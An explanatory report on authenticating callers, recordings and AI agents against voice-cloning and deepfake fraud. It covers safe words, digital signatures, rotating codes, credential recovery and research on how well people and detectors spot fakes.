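# Authenticating people and AI agents by prior arrangement: safe words, digital signatures, personhood credentials and content provenance

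## What a person, a recording or an AI agent has to prove

Authentication means using evidence arranged beforehand to check a claim about who or what one is dealing with. A password does this for an email account, and a passport does it at a border. Families and colleagues have mostly done without such arrangements because they could recognize each other's voices and faces. AI software can now imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech and put someone else's face into a live video call. Researchers, companies and governments have therefore proposed ways to arrange in advance how to authenticate people, recordings and AI agents (AI systems that act for someone, for example by calling, buying or writing). The main proposals are spoken code words, digital signatures, credentials showing that the holder is a real person, and signed records of where a photograph or recording came from.

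### One call, four questions

Deborah Del Mastro (2026), in *The Worst Day of My Life*, told a US Senate committee how a call in her daughter's voice cost her family $5,400. On the morning of 14 May 2026, a man rang her home in Martinez, California, and said that he had her daughter. Del Mastro then heard her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. The man demanded $20,000 and kept Del Mastro on the line for five and a half hours. He ordered her, and later her husband, from shop to shop to wire what they had to Mexico, in payments of $2,000, $500, $1,700 and $1,200. She heard the voice again about four hours in, before the last payment. The man eventually said that the daughter was free and outside a supermarket, but she was not there, and when Del Mastro rang her, she was at work.

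Del Mastro never mentions AI in her testimony, though the committee called its hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026). The claim that the voice was cloned comes from a local television report, *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), which appeared while the police were still investigating. Cloning is the likely explanation, but whether or not the voice was cloned, the family treated it as proof of identity, as people always have. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025), an essay on deepfake fraud, observes that the victims in several corporate cases also relied on voices and faces to confirm identity, which was reasonable while only the real person could supply them live. A call to a number that Del Mastro already had provided better evidence and ended the fraud.

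Del Mastro needed to know whether she was hearing her daughter. Other situations call for different proofs, and people often mistake one for another.

- Is this the person I know? A safe word (a spoken secret agreed in advance), a short code that two phones compute from a common key, or a signature from a relative's phone can answer this.
- Is this any real person? A website that wants one vote per human being may have no need of names. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person, and limits how many each person can have, without showing which person it is.
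- Where did this recording come from? Content provenance is a checkable record of a file's origin and later changes. The main open standard for it is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition known as C2PA.
- On whose authority does this agent act? A clinic that takes a call from an AI agent needs to know who the agent's principal is (the person or organisation it acts for) and what that principal has allowed it to do. A grant of limited authority in a form that others can check is a delegation.

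The Martinez call shows that authentication is of little use when it proves the wrong thing. The man giving the orders was presumably a real person and could have presented a personhood credential. A provenance record might have shown which software produced the daughter's voice, but a swindler has no reason to attach one. A genuine old recording of her crying could also have carried an accurate record without showing where she was that morning. Safe words have a different limitation because they require a shared secret, and a voter watching a video of a minister shares none with the minister.

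According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, provenance can establish where an AI agent came from and how it was built, but not whether it is doing what its principal intends at a given moment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) likewise argues that identifying an agent is not enough unless its identity is tied to what it does and produces. Some researchers therefore propose tokens that name the human principal and specify what the agent is authorised to do and for how long, an approach described in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026).

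### Detection, authentication and authorization

Detection means judging whether a recording or call is synthetic from the recording or call itself. Its advantage is that it requires no prior arrangement, so it could work on a call from a stranger. But even a perfect detector would answer none of the four questions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes that AI generation does not make content untrustworthy, and that AI can mislead without generated content. Someone who can no longer speak may call home using a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a scammer may use his real voice.

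The most widely used definitions of authentication come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the digital identity guidelines for US federal agencies. Under NIST's *Glossary*, a person authenticates by proving "possession and control" of an authenticator, such as a password or a device holding a key, that an organisation has already tied to that person's account. Recognising a voice does not meet this standard, and NIST rules out voice comparison as a means of authentication. It accepts other biometrics, such as fingerprints, only together with a physical device, and only if the system mistakes one person for another no more than once in 10,000 comparisons.

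Authorization concerns what an authenticated person or agent may do. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a 2024 fraud in which a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues at the engineering firm Arup. The worker suspected a trick at first but set the doubt aside because the faces and voices seemed right. Proper authentication would have exposed the impostors, but the firm's rules would still have to determine whether the real chief financial officer could order such a payment by video call without a second person's approval.

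### Shared secrets and signatures

A shared secret is information known only to the parties who use it to recognise each other. Suppose a mother and daughter agree on the word "heron". When a caller claims to be the daughter, the mother asks for the word and compares the answer with the one she remembers. The scheme needs no equipment, but because both people know the same word, anyone who learns it from one of them can impersonate either. The mother also cannot prove to a bank that her daughter said "heron", because she knew the word too and could have supplied it herself.

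A digital signature uses two keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. For an example of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, with numbers too small to be secure, suppose the daughter's public key is the pair 3 and 33, and her private key is 7.

- To sign the message 4, her phone raises 4 to the 7th power, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The signature is 16.
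- To check it, her mother's phone raises 16 to the 3rd power, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message, so the signature is good.
- If someone changes the message to 5 on the way, the check still yields 4, and the mother's phone rejects it.

The keys work as a pair because 33 is 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can therefore work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor. Real systems also sign a short digest of the message rather than the message.

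A server that checks shared secrets has to store them, so a break-in can expose them, and NIST requires the server to guard them against disclosure. A server that checks signatures stores only public keys, which it must protect from alteration but doesn't need to hide. Millions of viewers who will never meet a news photographer can also check a single signature on a photograph, whereas a code word works only among the people who agreed on it.

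### Replay and relay

A secret or a signature is not enough if an attacker can overhear or record it and use it again, which is called replay. Passwords are vulnerable to replay because the right answer never changes, so an eavesdropper who hears "heron" today can say it tomorrow. Signatures are vulnerable too, and NIST lists replay among the threats that a signature alone does not protect against. If an attacker records a signed message reading "pay the bearer $500" and sends it again, the signature is still valid.

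The usual fix is challenge and response. The checking side sends a nonce, a fresh value that it never repeats with the same key, and the other side combines it with its secret. In the toy example, the mother's phone might send 7 as today's challenge. The daughter's phone signs it and returns 28, which is valid because 28 cubed leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Yesterday's recorded signature, 16, matches only the message 4, so it fails today's challenge. NIST requires challenges of at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion different values. A clock can replace the challenge. A rotating code, computed from a shared key and the current time, expires within seconds or minutes.

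Fresh answers do not stop a relay attack, in which the attacker passes one party's genuine answers to another in real time. For example, a swindler can phone the mother, posing as the daughter, while an accomplice phones the daughter, posing as the mother. When the mother asks for the current code, the accomplice asks the daughter for it, and the swindler repeats her answer to the mother. Both women accept an impostor, even though the code is correct and only seconds old.

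Devices can prevent an impostor from passing on someone else's answer by making the answer depend on the connection as well as on the challenge. The phone signs the challenge together with an identifier of the encrypted channel in use, or keeps a separate key for each website address, so an answer given to an impostor does not work on the real site. Codes that a person types in are not tied to a particular session, so NIST does not count them as resistant to phishing (tricking people into giving their proof to an impostor). A word or code spoken over the telephone can be passed on in the same way.

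### The life of a credential

Control of a word, a phone or a key is evidence about a person only if someone has linked it to that person. Someone must also replace the credential if it is lost and cancel it if it is stolen. Every prior arrangement, even a family's code word, therefore involves enrolment, use, recovery and revocation, and an attacker can target whichever is weakest.

When a person enrols for a credential, an attacker may intercept the device or its key on the way to its owner, or add the attacker's own device to the owner's account. Under NIST's rules, if an account has only a password, that password is enough to add a stronger authenticator. Sakimura (2025) warns in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* that a thief with the weak credential can hijack the account by attaching a strong one, and then look like a well-authenticated owner. NIST's safeguard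 is to notify the owner through a separate channel whenever an authenticator is added. A family that agrees on its code word by text message takes a similar risk, because the message stays on every phone that received it.

While an authenticator is in use, an attacker can target its owner as well as its cryptography. NIST's list of threats includes phishing, malicious software and authentication fatigue, in which the attacker triggers one approval request after another until the owner accepts one to make them stop. NIST concedes that authentication can do virtually nothing if the owner colludes with the attacker.

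NIST identifies account recovery as the weak point of many systems. A person who has lost a credential has little left to prove their identity with, and the cost of running call centres pushes organisations towards cheap and less secure substitutes. NIST recognises several recovery routes: a code saved at enrolment, a code sent to an address already on file, a code sent to a trusted associate, or a repeat of the original identity check. An attacker can try to persuade any person who helps with recovery. Families that use a safe word face the same problem, because a frightened relative or an impostor might say "I've forgotten our word, what was it?" on the phone.

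Revocation cancels a credential that is no longer safe. It fails when nobody notices that it is needed, as when someone sells an old laptop that still holds working keys. NIST judges that leaving a compromised credential valid usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. To revoke a code word that somebody has said on an open line, a family chooses a new one and tells every member, which repeats enrolment.

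### How much people lose to scams

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that scammers took at least $68 billion from 15.1 million American adults, or 6 percent, in 2025. Victims reported only $16 billion in losses to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Gallup's estimate comes from a national sample of 5,173 adults, of whom roughly 300 were victims. A few very large losses account for much of the total, since the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. The estimate may also be too low, because Gallup asked each household only about its costliest scam. The sponsors include JPMorganChase, Meta and AT&T, which have a stake in who is blamed for scams.

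AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a separate poll of 1,133 adults in February 2026, found that 17 percent had at some time lost money to a scam and 24 percent had given away personal information. Gallup found that more adults had ever lost money to a scam (24 percent) but fewer received scam attempts every day (41 percent). The two surveys worded their questions differently, which may explain some of the gap.

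Both surveys count scams of every kind, most of which need no AI. In Gallup's data, scammers most often impersonated technical support staff (19 percent of scams) and bank employees (15 percent), and families don't have code words with either. Older people were more likely to report the Martinez pattern. Among people who had encountered scam attempts, AP-NORC found that 21 percent of those aged 60 or over had encountered someone posing as a friend or relative, compared with 6 percent of those under 30.

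The share that involves AI is hard to determine. In Gallup's survey, 12 percent of the scams included AI or a deepfake, according to respondents, but that is a share of cases, not of the $68 billion. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million out of nearly $21 billion, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum and the real toll as likely far higher. All these figures depend on victims noticing that AI was involved, so they might all miss someone who, like Del Mastro, described a call without mentioning AI.

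## The case for detecting fakes, and how well detection works

Detection needs no prior arrangement, so a phone company could run a detector on every call, including calls between strangers, and a video site could run one on every upload. Nobody would have to think of a test question while frightened. Detection also works without the help of the fake's maker, unlike a watermark, which is a hidden signal the maker has to add. If the voice Del Mastro heard was a clone, a detector on her phone might have warned her in the first minutes of the call.

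Businesses have a further reason to want detection. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, point out that a family can often defeat an impostor by calling back or asking a personal question, whereas the call centres of banks, insurers and government agencies handle millions of calls. Some of these organisations, including insurers, have no system for enrolling customers in stronger protection, so they need a method that requires no earlier information about the caller.

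### How a detector works

According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), all current audio detectors have the same basic design. A feature extractor turns the sound into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier turns those into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic. Engineers once designed all the features by hand, such as measures of how a voice's energy spreads across high and low frequencies, and some of these are still useful. Many newer detectors take their features from a large model that has already learned the patterns of real speech from unlabelled recordings. XLS-R, a widely used example, learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages. Developers then train the classifier on speech labelled real or fake.

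Whoever runs the detector must choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a clip as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips wrongly flagged. A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0%, and random guessing gives 50%.

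The best detectors mostly pick up tiny flaws in the sound wave, and King warns that some of these are accidents of the training data. Some synthetic clips contain digital silence, a complete absence of sound that no microphone records in a real room. In two standard collections, the real clips also had longer silences at the beginning and end, so a detector could do well by measuring the silences. An attacker can defeat such a detector by adding background noise. Detectors can also mistake genuine speech for fake, because internet calls may use the same kind of AI-based compression as many speech generators, which leaves similar traces. King concludes that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

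### What people can hear and see

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether a clip of speech was real or fake. Half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 138 systems that turn text into speech or change one voice into another. Players could replay a clip as often as they liked, and after each answer they saw whether the clip was real and how a software detector had classified it. Müller and other colleagues ran the same game in 2021 with 472 people and fakes from 13 systems.

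Between the two studies, listeners' accuracy on fakes hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%), but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of recordings in general, not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. They worry that this suspicion will weaken genuine recordings as evidence in journalism and in court.

Accuracy on fakes was steady overall but differed widely between generators. Players caught 74.9% of the fakes from older designs but only 65.4% of those from commercial services and autoregressive models, which predict each piece of speech from the pieces before it. These are also the generators that scammers can get most easily. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15, which suggests that practice helped a little, although weaker players may have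 quit sooner.

The software detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% of the time on speech from autoregressive models and 84.7% on speech from diffusion models, which refine random noise into speech. The abstract's claim of more than 94.5% "across all conditions" is therefore too strong. The in-house detector was trained partly on private data, and Müller and Choong do not report how many of the 138 systems were represented in its training data. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices of the kind tested.

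The human results are also limited because the players chose to take part, were mostly young and heard only English. The game offered difficult fakes more often than easy ones, so players judged some systems far more often than others, and the averages do not represent the fakes in circulation. Some of the real clips came from collections that did not exist in 2021, which may partly explain the fall in trust.

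In a much smaller experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) played 16 short scam pitches to 22 people, who correctly identified the speaker as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. That figure counts "unsure" answers as wrong, so it does not show that people did worse than guessing. A separate analysis found that they could barely tell the human and AI voices apart. Many took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, although the human and AI scripts contained the same hesitations. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was "AI". The AI voices were generic ones from a commercial service, not clones, so the experiment does not show how well people recognise a copy of a voice they know.

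*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well 30 volunteers could tell cloned voices from real ones. The volunteers heard the real voices of four newsreaders, then judged a mixture of real clips and clones. They were right 68% of the time when they only listened and 66% when they also had to watch for certain digits on a screen, a difference small enough to be chance. Watching for digits is a much milder distraction than being told that someone has kidnapped your daughter. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a fake only 37% of the time.

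For video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) tested young adults on clips of public figures. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested students on silent five-second clips of people speaking, with fakes from seven recent video generators.

| Study | Participants and material | Correct on real | Correct on fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 players, speech | 64.1% | 71.2% |
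| Gohsen and colleagues | 30 volunteers, newsreaders' voices | 70% | 63% |
| Chen and Goh | 195 adults aged 21 to 40, video with sound | 79% | 72% |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 students, silent video | 76.0% | 52.6% |

In all but the first of these studies, people were more likely to accept a fake than to reject a real recording. General distrust is therefore not yet well established. However, among these researchers, only Müller and Choong repeated an earlier test, which is necessary to show a change over time.

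Viewers sometimes cannot tell the newest fake videos from real ones. The students called 25.2% of the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a still image of a real person fake, and they called 24.0% of the real videos fake too. Longer clips with sound may be easier to judge. Which?, the British consumer organisation, showed 514 adults three videos each in March 2026 and reported that 70% failed to sort all three correctly. Based on its breakdown of the scores, about 64% of the individual judgements were right, close to the results of the other studies.

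### Familiar and unfamiliar generators

Software is usually better than people at spotting the kinds of fakes it was trained on. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 participants correctly judged 63.3% of videos from a well-known older collection. Detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the same videos. When participants were told the right answers and shown the same videos again, their accuracy rose only to 68.0%. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

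A detector's performance can fall sharply when the generator is new to it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the technology behind voice-based login in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each speaker. Their login system compared each clone with the real speaker's voice, at a setting meant to accept only one human impostor in 10,000. It accepted 43.1% of the clones from one program, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. Hong and colleagues call such systems commercial, but they tested a research model they had trained themselves.

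They then added a detector as a second line of defence. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on clips from the three programs it was trained on. On clips from eight other systems the rate was 24.84%, so at that setting it would miss about a quarter of the fakes and flag about a quarter of the genuine speech. The second test used only 326 clips, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A change of language mattered much less. The detector was trained on Mandarin, and its equal error rates on two English collections were 3.48% and 4.59%.

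Other benchmarks show the same pattern. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that detectors trained on a standard 2019 collection have equal error rates of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 freely downloadable detectors were right between 47.63% and 62.89% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%, and that one of the nine labelled every clip as fake. It attributes these results to old training data. Both papers promote a company's own detector, and the company benefits if buyers think badly of the free ones.

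Commercial detectors have trouble as well. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that a leading commercial speech detector had an equal error rate below 0.1% on clean older recordings but 15.14% on a Mandarin collection with heavier distortion. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. Experts using several tools may also disagree. The consumer group Which? sent eight fake videos, mostly adverts from social media, to a team at Kingston University, whose tools found only three conclusively fake. A second expert had time to check three of the eight and called all three fake, but the Kingston team had identified those three as real.

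Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors on video. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The test measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on a newer collection of face swaps and similar fakes, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on fully generated videos.

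### Is detection losing?

Detection researchers reply that these failures come mostly from outdated training. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of their nine detectors on videos from a single free generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. It scored at least 93.1% on videos from three commercial generators it had not been trained on, made by Google, Alibaba and SpaceX's AI division. Newer fakes therefore still contain traces that software can find, even where people cannot. The LTX videos that the students could not tell from real ones were among the easier fakes for several of the original detectors to identify.

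There is similar evidence for speech. The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a public competition, tested detectors on 16 kinds of attack absent from the training data, including some designed to fool detectors. They also passed some of the clips through telephone lines and compression. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* gives an equal error rate of 2.59% for the best entry among those allowed to use outside data, against 29.12% for a standard detector. Hong and colleagues found that moderate background noise raised their detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but that training on noisy examples brought it down to 2.55%.

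But retraining does not always work. The detector trained on HunyuanVideo did no better than before on a fourth commercial generator, Kling 3.0, where it scored 69.9%. When Shykula and colleagues trained it on LTX videos instead, its average score across all the generators fell. Defenders cannot know in advance which examples will help against a new generator, and attackers can try several generators and use whichever one evades detection. Hong and colleagues observe that new speech generators appear every month, whereas retraining can take months or years. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* argues for a detector that its operators update continually. King suggests relying less on known fakes and more on a precise model of real speech, but also expects people to build generators specifically to evade detectors.

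Detection is losing when people watch the newest silent videos, and when any detector is no longer updated, but not when well-trained software checks fakes from familiar generators. It is still uncertain how much damage fakes from an unfamiliar generator can do before detectors catch up.

### Asking the caller to turn or whistle

A live challenge is meant to expose a fake by asking the caller to do something that is easy for a person but hard for software that is altering a voice or face during the call. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed tasks such as turning the head, holding a hand in front of the face, humming and whistling. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for voice calls and added two checks. One confirms that the caller performed the task, and the other confirms that the voice stayed the same, so that an impostor cannot briefly switch off the cloning software.

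Mittal and colleagues tested 20 such tasks. They collected 18,600 recordings from 100 people and used voice-changing software to make 1.6 million fakes from them. They gave each recording a score for how badly it had come out:

score = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

Here C is 1 if the caller performed the task and 0 if not, W is the share of words lost, and R is a naturalness rating out of 5. For example, a genuine caller who whispers as asked, loses a tenth of the words and gets a rating of 4 scores ⅓ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.1. A fake that fails to whisper, loses four-tenths of the words and gets a rating of 3 scores ⅓ × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4), or 0.6.

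This score barely separated real voices from fake ones on ordinary speech, with an AUC of 56.0%. The average AUC rose to 88.7% with the ten best tasks. It was 97% for speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth and 92% for whispering, but only 54% for coughing or whistling and 51% for clapping. Some tasks were also hard for honest callers. Only 43% of the real recordings passed as speech with a held nose.

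The useful tasks change as voice changers improve. Six of the nine tasks in an earlier study no longer worked against the newer voice changer that Mittal and colleagues used, and some of their own ten may have stopped working since 2024. On a more difficult set of recordings, they found that people were right 72.6% of the time and detection software 87.7%. When people decided but deferred to the software whenever they were unsure, accuracy was 84.5%, lower than with the software alone.

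Video challenges have the same weakness. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports 108 live sessions in which six people appeared either as themselves or behind a real-time face swap. A detector not trained on either of the two face-swapping programs had an AUC of 87.8% while the person sat still and 98.8% across a series of random gestures. Some of that gain may come from more footage, because the still part lasted only two seconds. Turning the head seemed to help, though the sample was too small to be sure. Covering part of the face made detection worse against one program, from 91.0% to 84.0%, probably because that program has a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face looking natural.

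The swaps also slowed the responses. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to complete a gesture, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two programs, though a faster computer could shrink that difference. The complete system missed two of 72 attacks and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions, or one in nine, which is too many for a bank to keep using it.

### When most calls are genuine

Most tests use about as many fakes as real recordings, but fakes are presumably rare on a telephone network. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 calls are fake and that a detector is right 94.5% of the time on both kinds, the overall accuracy in Müller and Choong's study.

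- It catches 94.5% of the 100 fake calls, or about 95.
- It wrongly flags 5.5% of the 99,900 genuine calls, or about 5,495.

With these numbers, only about one alarm in 59 (1.7%) is correct. In general, if p is the share of calls that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of genuine calls that it flags, the chance that a flagged call is fake is ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one genuine call in 1,000. An operator can get closer to that by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more fakes.

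The same detector is far more useful where fakes are common. If investigators have reason to think that half the recordings in a file are fake, 94.5% of its alarms will be correct. In the call example, the detector is also useful when it raises no alarm, because only about one unflagged call in 17,000 is fake, compared with one in 1,000 of all calls. An unflagged call does not offer that reassurance if a swindler uses a generator that the detector does not recognise.

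Defenders of automatic screening can answer that an alarm need not block a call. Mittal and colleagues propose labelling suspicious calls and letting the person who answers decide. A second check can then remove most of the false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 89 true alarms and 302 false ones would remain. But two detectors trained on similar recordings are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different kind of evidence, such as a call back to a number already on file.

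## The case for agreeing on a secret: safe words and rotating codes

A secret agreed on by two people can help them recognize each other regardless of how the caller sounds. Cloning software learns a voice from recordings, so if the secret was never recorded, a swindler has to learn it some other way, however good the clone is.

The first safety tip in the FBI's public notice *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (3 December 2024) is to agree on a secret word. The same list includes listening closely for signs of voice cloning, which is weaker advice because listeners in the largest test missed nearly three in ten fakes. The FBI recommended a secret word again in May 2025 and in a December warning about faked kidnappings (FBI, 2025). Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, Hong Kong's financial education council and the police in Shizuoka, Japan,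 give similar advice, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026).

A safe word is free and works on any telephone, including a borrowed one. It doesn't require a company, so users don't need an account and no issuer can leak the secret or refuse to grant it. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends code words in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. He considers them simple and hard to subvert, provided people stay calm enough to ask for them.

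### Who asks and who answers

Most official notices say little about how to use the word. Putting the fuller guides together gives this procedure:

1. The family chooses a word in person and everyone memorises it.
2. When a caller who claims to be a relative asks for money or help, the person who answered the phone asks for the word.
3. The caller says it. The person who answered never says it first, and gives no hints.
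4. If the caller cannot say it, the person who answered hangs up and rings the relative on a number they already have. If the relative does not pick up, they try other members of the family.

A safe word doesn't authenticate a caller if the person being called says it first. *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* cites a CBS News interview in which the head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American charity, described victims who had done this.

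But letting the caller speak first protects only people who receive calls. Suppose a scammer texts a mother, "I've broken my phone, ring me on this number". If she rings it, she is the caller and would give the scammer the word. Callers should therefore say the word only when they have dialled a number they already had.

Failing to give the safe word does not prove fraud. A frightened relative may have forgotten it, and a caller who claims to be holding someone's daughter can say that she is not allowed to speak. Calling the relative back usually settles the matter, and the FBI advises trying to reach them before considering a ransom. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's guide *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends hanging up even if the caller begs to stay on the line.

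Calling back works well, but a family still needs a safe word for when nobody can call back, such as when a daughter has lost her phone abroad and is calling from a stranger's.

### Questions about shared memories

Two people who have not agreed on a word can ask each other about something only they know. The best-known example is a call to a Ferrari executive in July 2024. Lepido (2024) reconstructed the episode in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, using messages and accounts from people familiar with it.

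The executive received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. In a phone call afterwards, a caller with Vigna's southern Italian accent said that the matter was too confidential for his usual phone and that the deal required a currency transaction. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonations, apologised, and said that he needed to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of the book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

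The question worked well because it was about a recent, private conversation, so the swindler could not have prepared for it. The executive could also ask a different question next time, so an overheard answer would be useless. But he was already suspicious when he asked, so the case does not show that people think of such questions when a fake is convincing.

Many shared memories are easier to research than a book recommendation. In 2008, David Kernell broke into the email account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering her security questions. The textbook chapter *Security* recounts that one question was where she had met her spouse. Palin grew up in Wasilla, Alaska, and after some research and several attempts Kernell found the answer, "Wasilla High". An impostor on the phone would get fewer attempts than the website allowed Kernell, but could do the same research.

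An impostor can also ask such a question first and get the other person to reveal a private fact, as Alexander and Goldberg (2007) point out in *Improved User Authentication in Off-The-Record Messaging*. A swindler posing as a son might ask his mother where the family spent Easter, then use her answer to convince his father. The person who received the call should therefore choose the question and answer none in return until the caller has passed.

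### How hard a word is to guess

The safest way to choose a word is at random. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), an American digital rights group, publishes a list with one word for each of the 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 7,776 possible rolls of five dice. A scammer who knows the list but not the word has a 1 in 7,776 chance of guessing it on the first try.

Security researchers usually measure this in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number of equally likely possibilities. A word from the list of 7,776 has about 12.9 bits (log₂ 7,776), and a word from EFF's shorter list of 1,296 has about 10.3. EFF recommends at least six words for a passphrase, because a computer attacking a stolen file can try a huge number of guesses. A scammer on the phone has to make each guess aloud to someone who can hang up, so one word is enough for most families. Two words from the longer list would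 reduce the chance of a single guess being right to about 1 in 60 million.

Words that people choose are easier to guess, though how much easier depends on what the swindler knows. If he can narrow a family's likely choices to 20 equally probable words, the secret has only 4.3 bits of entropy, and his first guess is almost 400 times as likely to succeed as it would be against a random word. The staff of Scientific American described choosing a nickname, a story from a father's childhood and a word kept since school. A former partner could guess these, even if a stranger might never do so. StaySafeOnline warns against birthdays and pets' names, and accepts inside jokes only if outsiders could not work them out.

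Random words are harder to remember, so Farid suggests that relatives ask each other for the word from time to time. They should do this in person, because anyone who overhears a fixed word on a call, even a bystander near a speakerphone, can reuse it. For the same reason, a word is best replaced after one use in a call. A family could agree on a list of words and cross off each one after using it, but a phone can generate a practically endless list automatically.

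### A code that changes every 30 seconds

*Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code* (Eden, 2026) proposes that families use the authenticator apps many people already have for logging in to websites. When Eden was a boy, his family had a password in case a stranger offered him a lift home from school. He replaces it with a rotating code that every member's phone computes from one shared key.

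M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, also known as RFC 6238, define the calculation that these apps use:

T = (current time − T₀) ÷ X, rounded down

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

K is the shared key. The time is in seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ is normally 0 and X normally 30, so T counts the half-minutes since then. HMAC-SHA-1 mixes the key and T into 20 bytes that look random, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from them to the key. Truncate turns those bytes into a short number.

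M'Raihi and colleagues publish test values so that programmers can check their work. One uses the key "12345678901234567890" and a time of 59 seconds.

- 59 ÷ 30 is 1.97, so T is 1.
- The phone computes the 20 bytes from the key and the number 1. The last half-byte determines which four consecutive bytes it should take.
- It drops the first bit of those four bytes and reads the rest as a whole number, 1,094,287,082.
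- The published eight-digit code is 94287082. An app that displays six digits would show 287082.

A second later T becomes 2 and the code changes. M'Raihi and colleagues conclude that an attacker without the key can do no better than guess.

To set up Eden's scheme, the family gathers around one laptop, which displays a new random key as a QR code. Everyone scans it into their authenticator app and checks that all the phones show the same six-digit code. Suppose the daughter later calls her mother while the code is 287082. The mother asks for the first three digits, and the daughter reads out 287. The daughter then asks for the last three, and her mother reads out 082.

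Each person reads only half of the six-digit code, because a swindler who heard all of it could reply "yes, that's right". Splitting the code makes both people show that they hold the key, without waiting for the next code. An impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing three digits, which Eden considers acceptable. That is higher than the 1 in 7,776 chance of guessing a random word, but repeated use doesn't make rotating codes less secure. An editor at Scientific American had already described using the same check with his brother.

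Eden lists five ways in which the scheme can fail:

- A thief or hacker who gets into one of the phones can read out the code.
- A relative whom somebody is threatening can read it out too.
- An attacker between two relatives can pass each one's digits to the other.
- Any relative can pose as any other, because they all hold the same key.
- The phones' clocks may drift apart, so that they show different codes.

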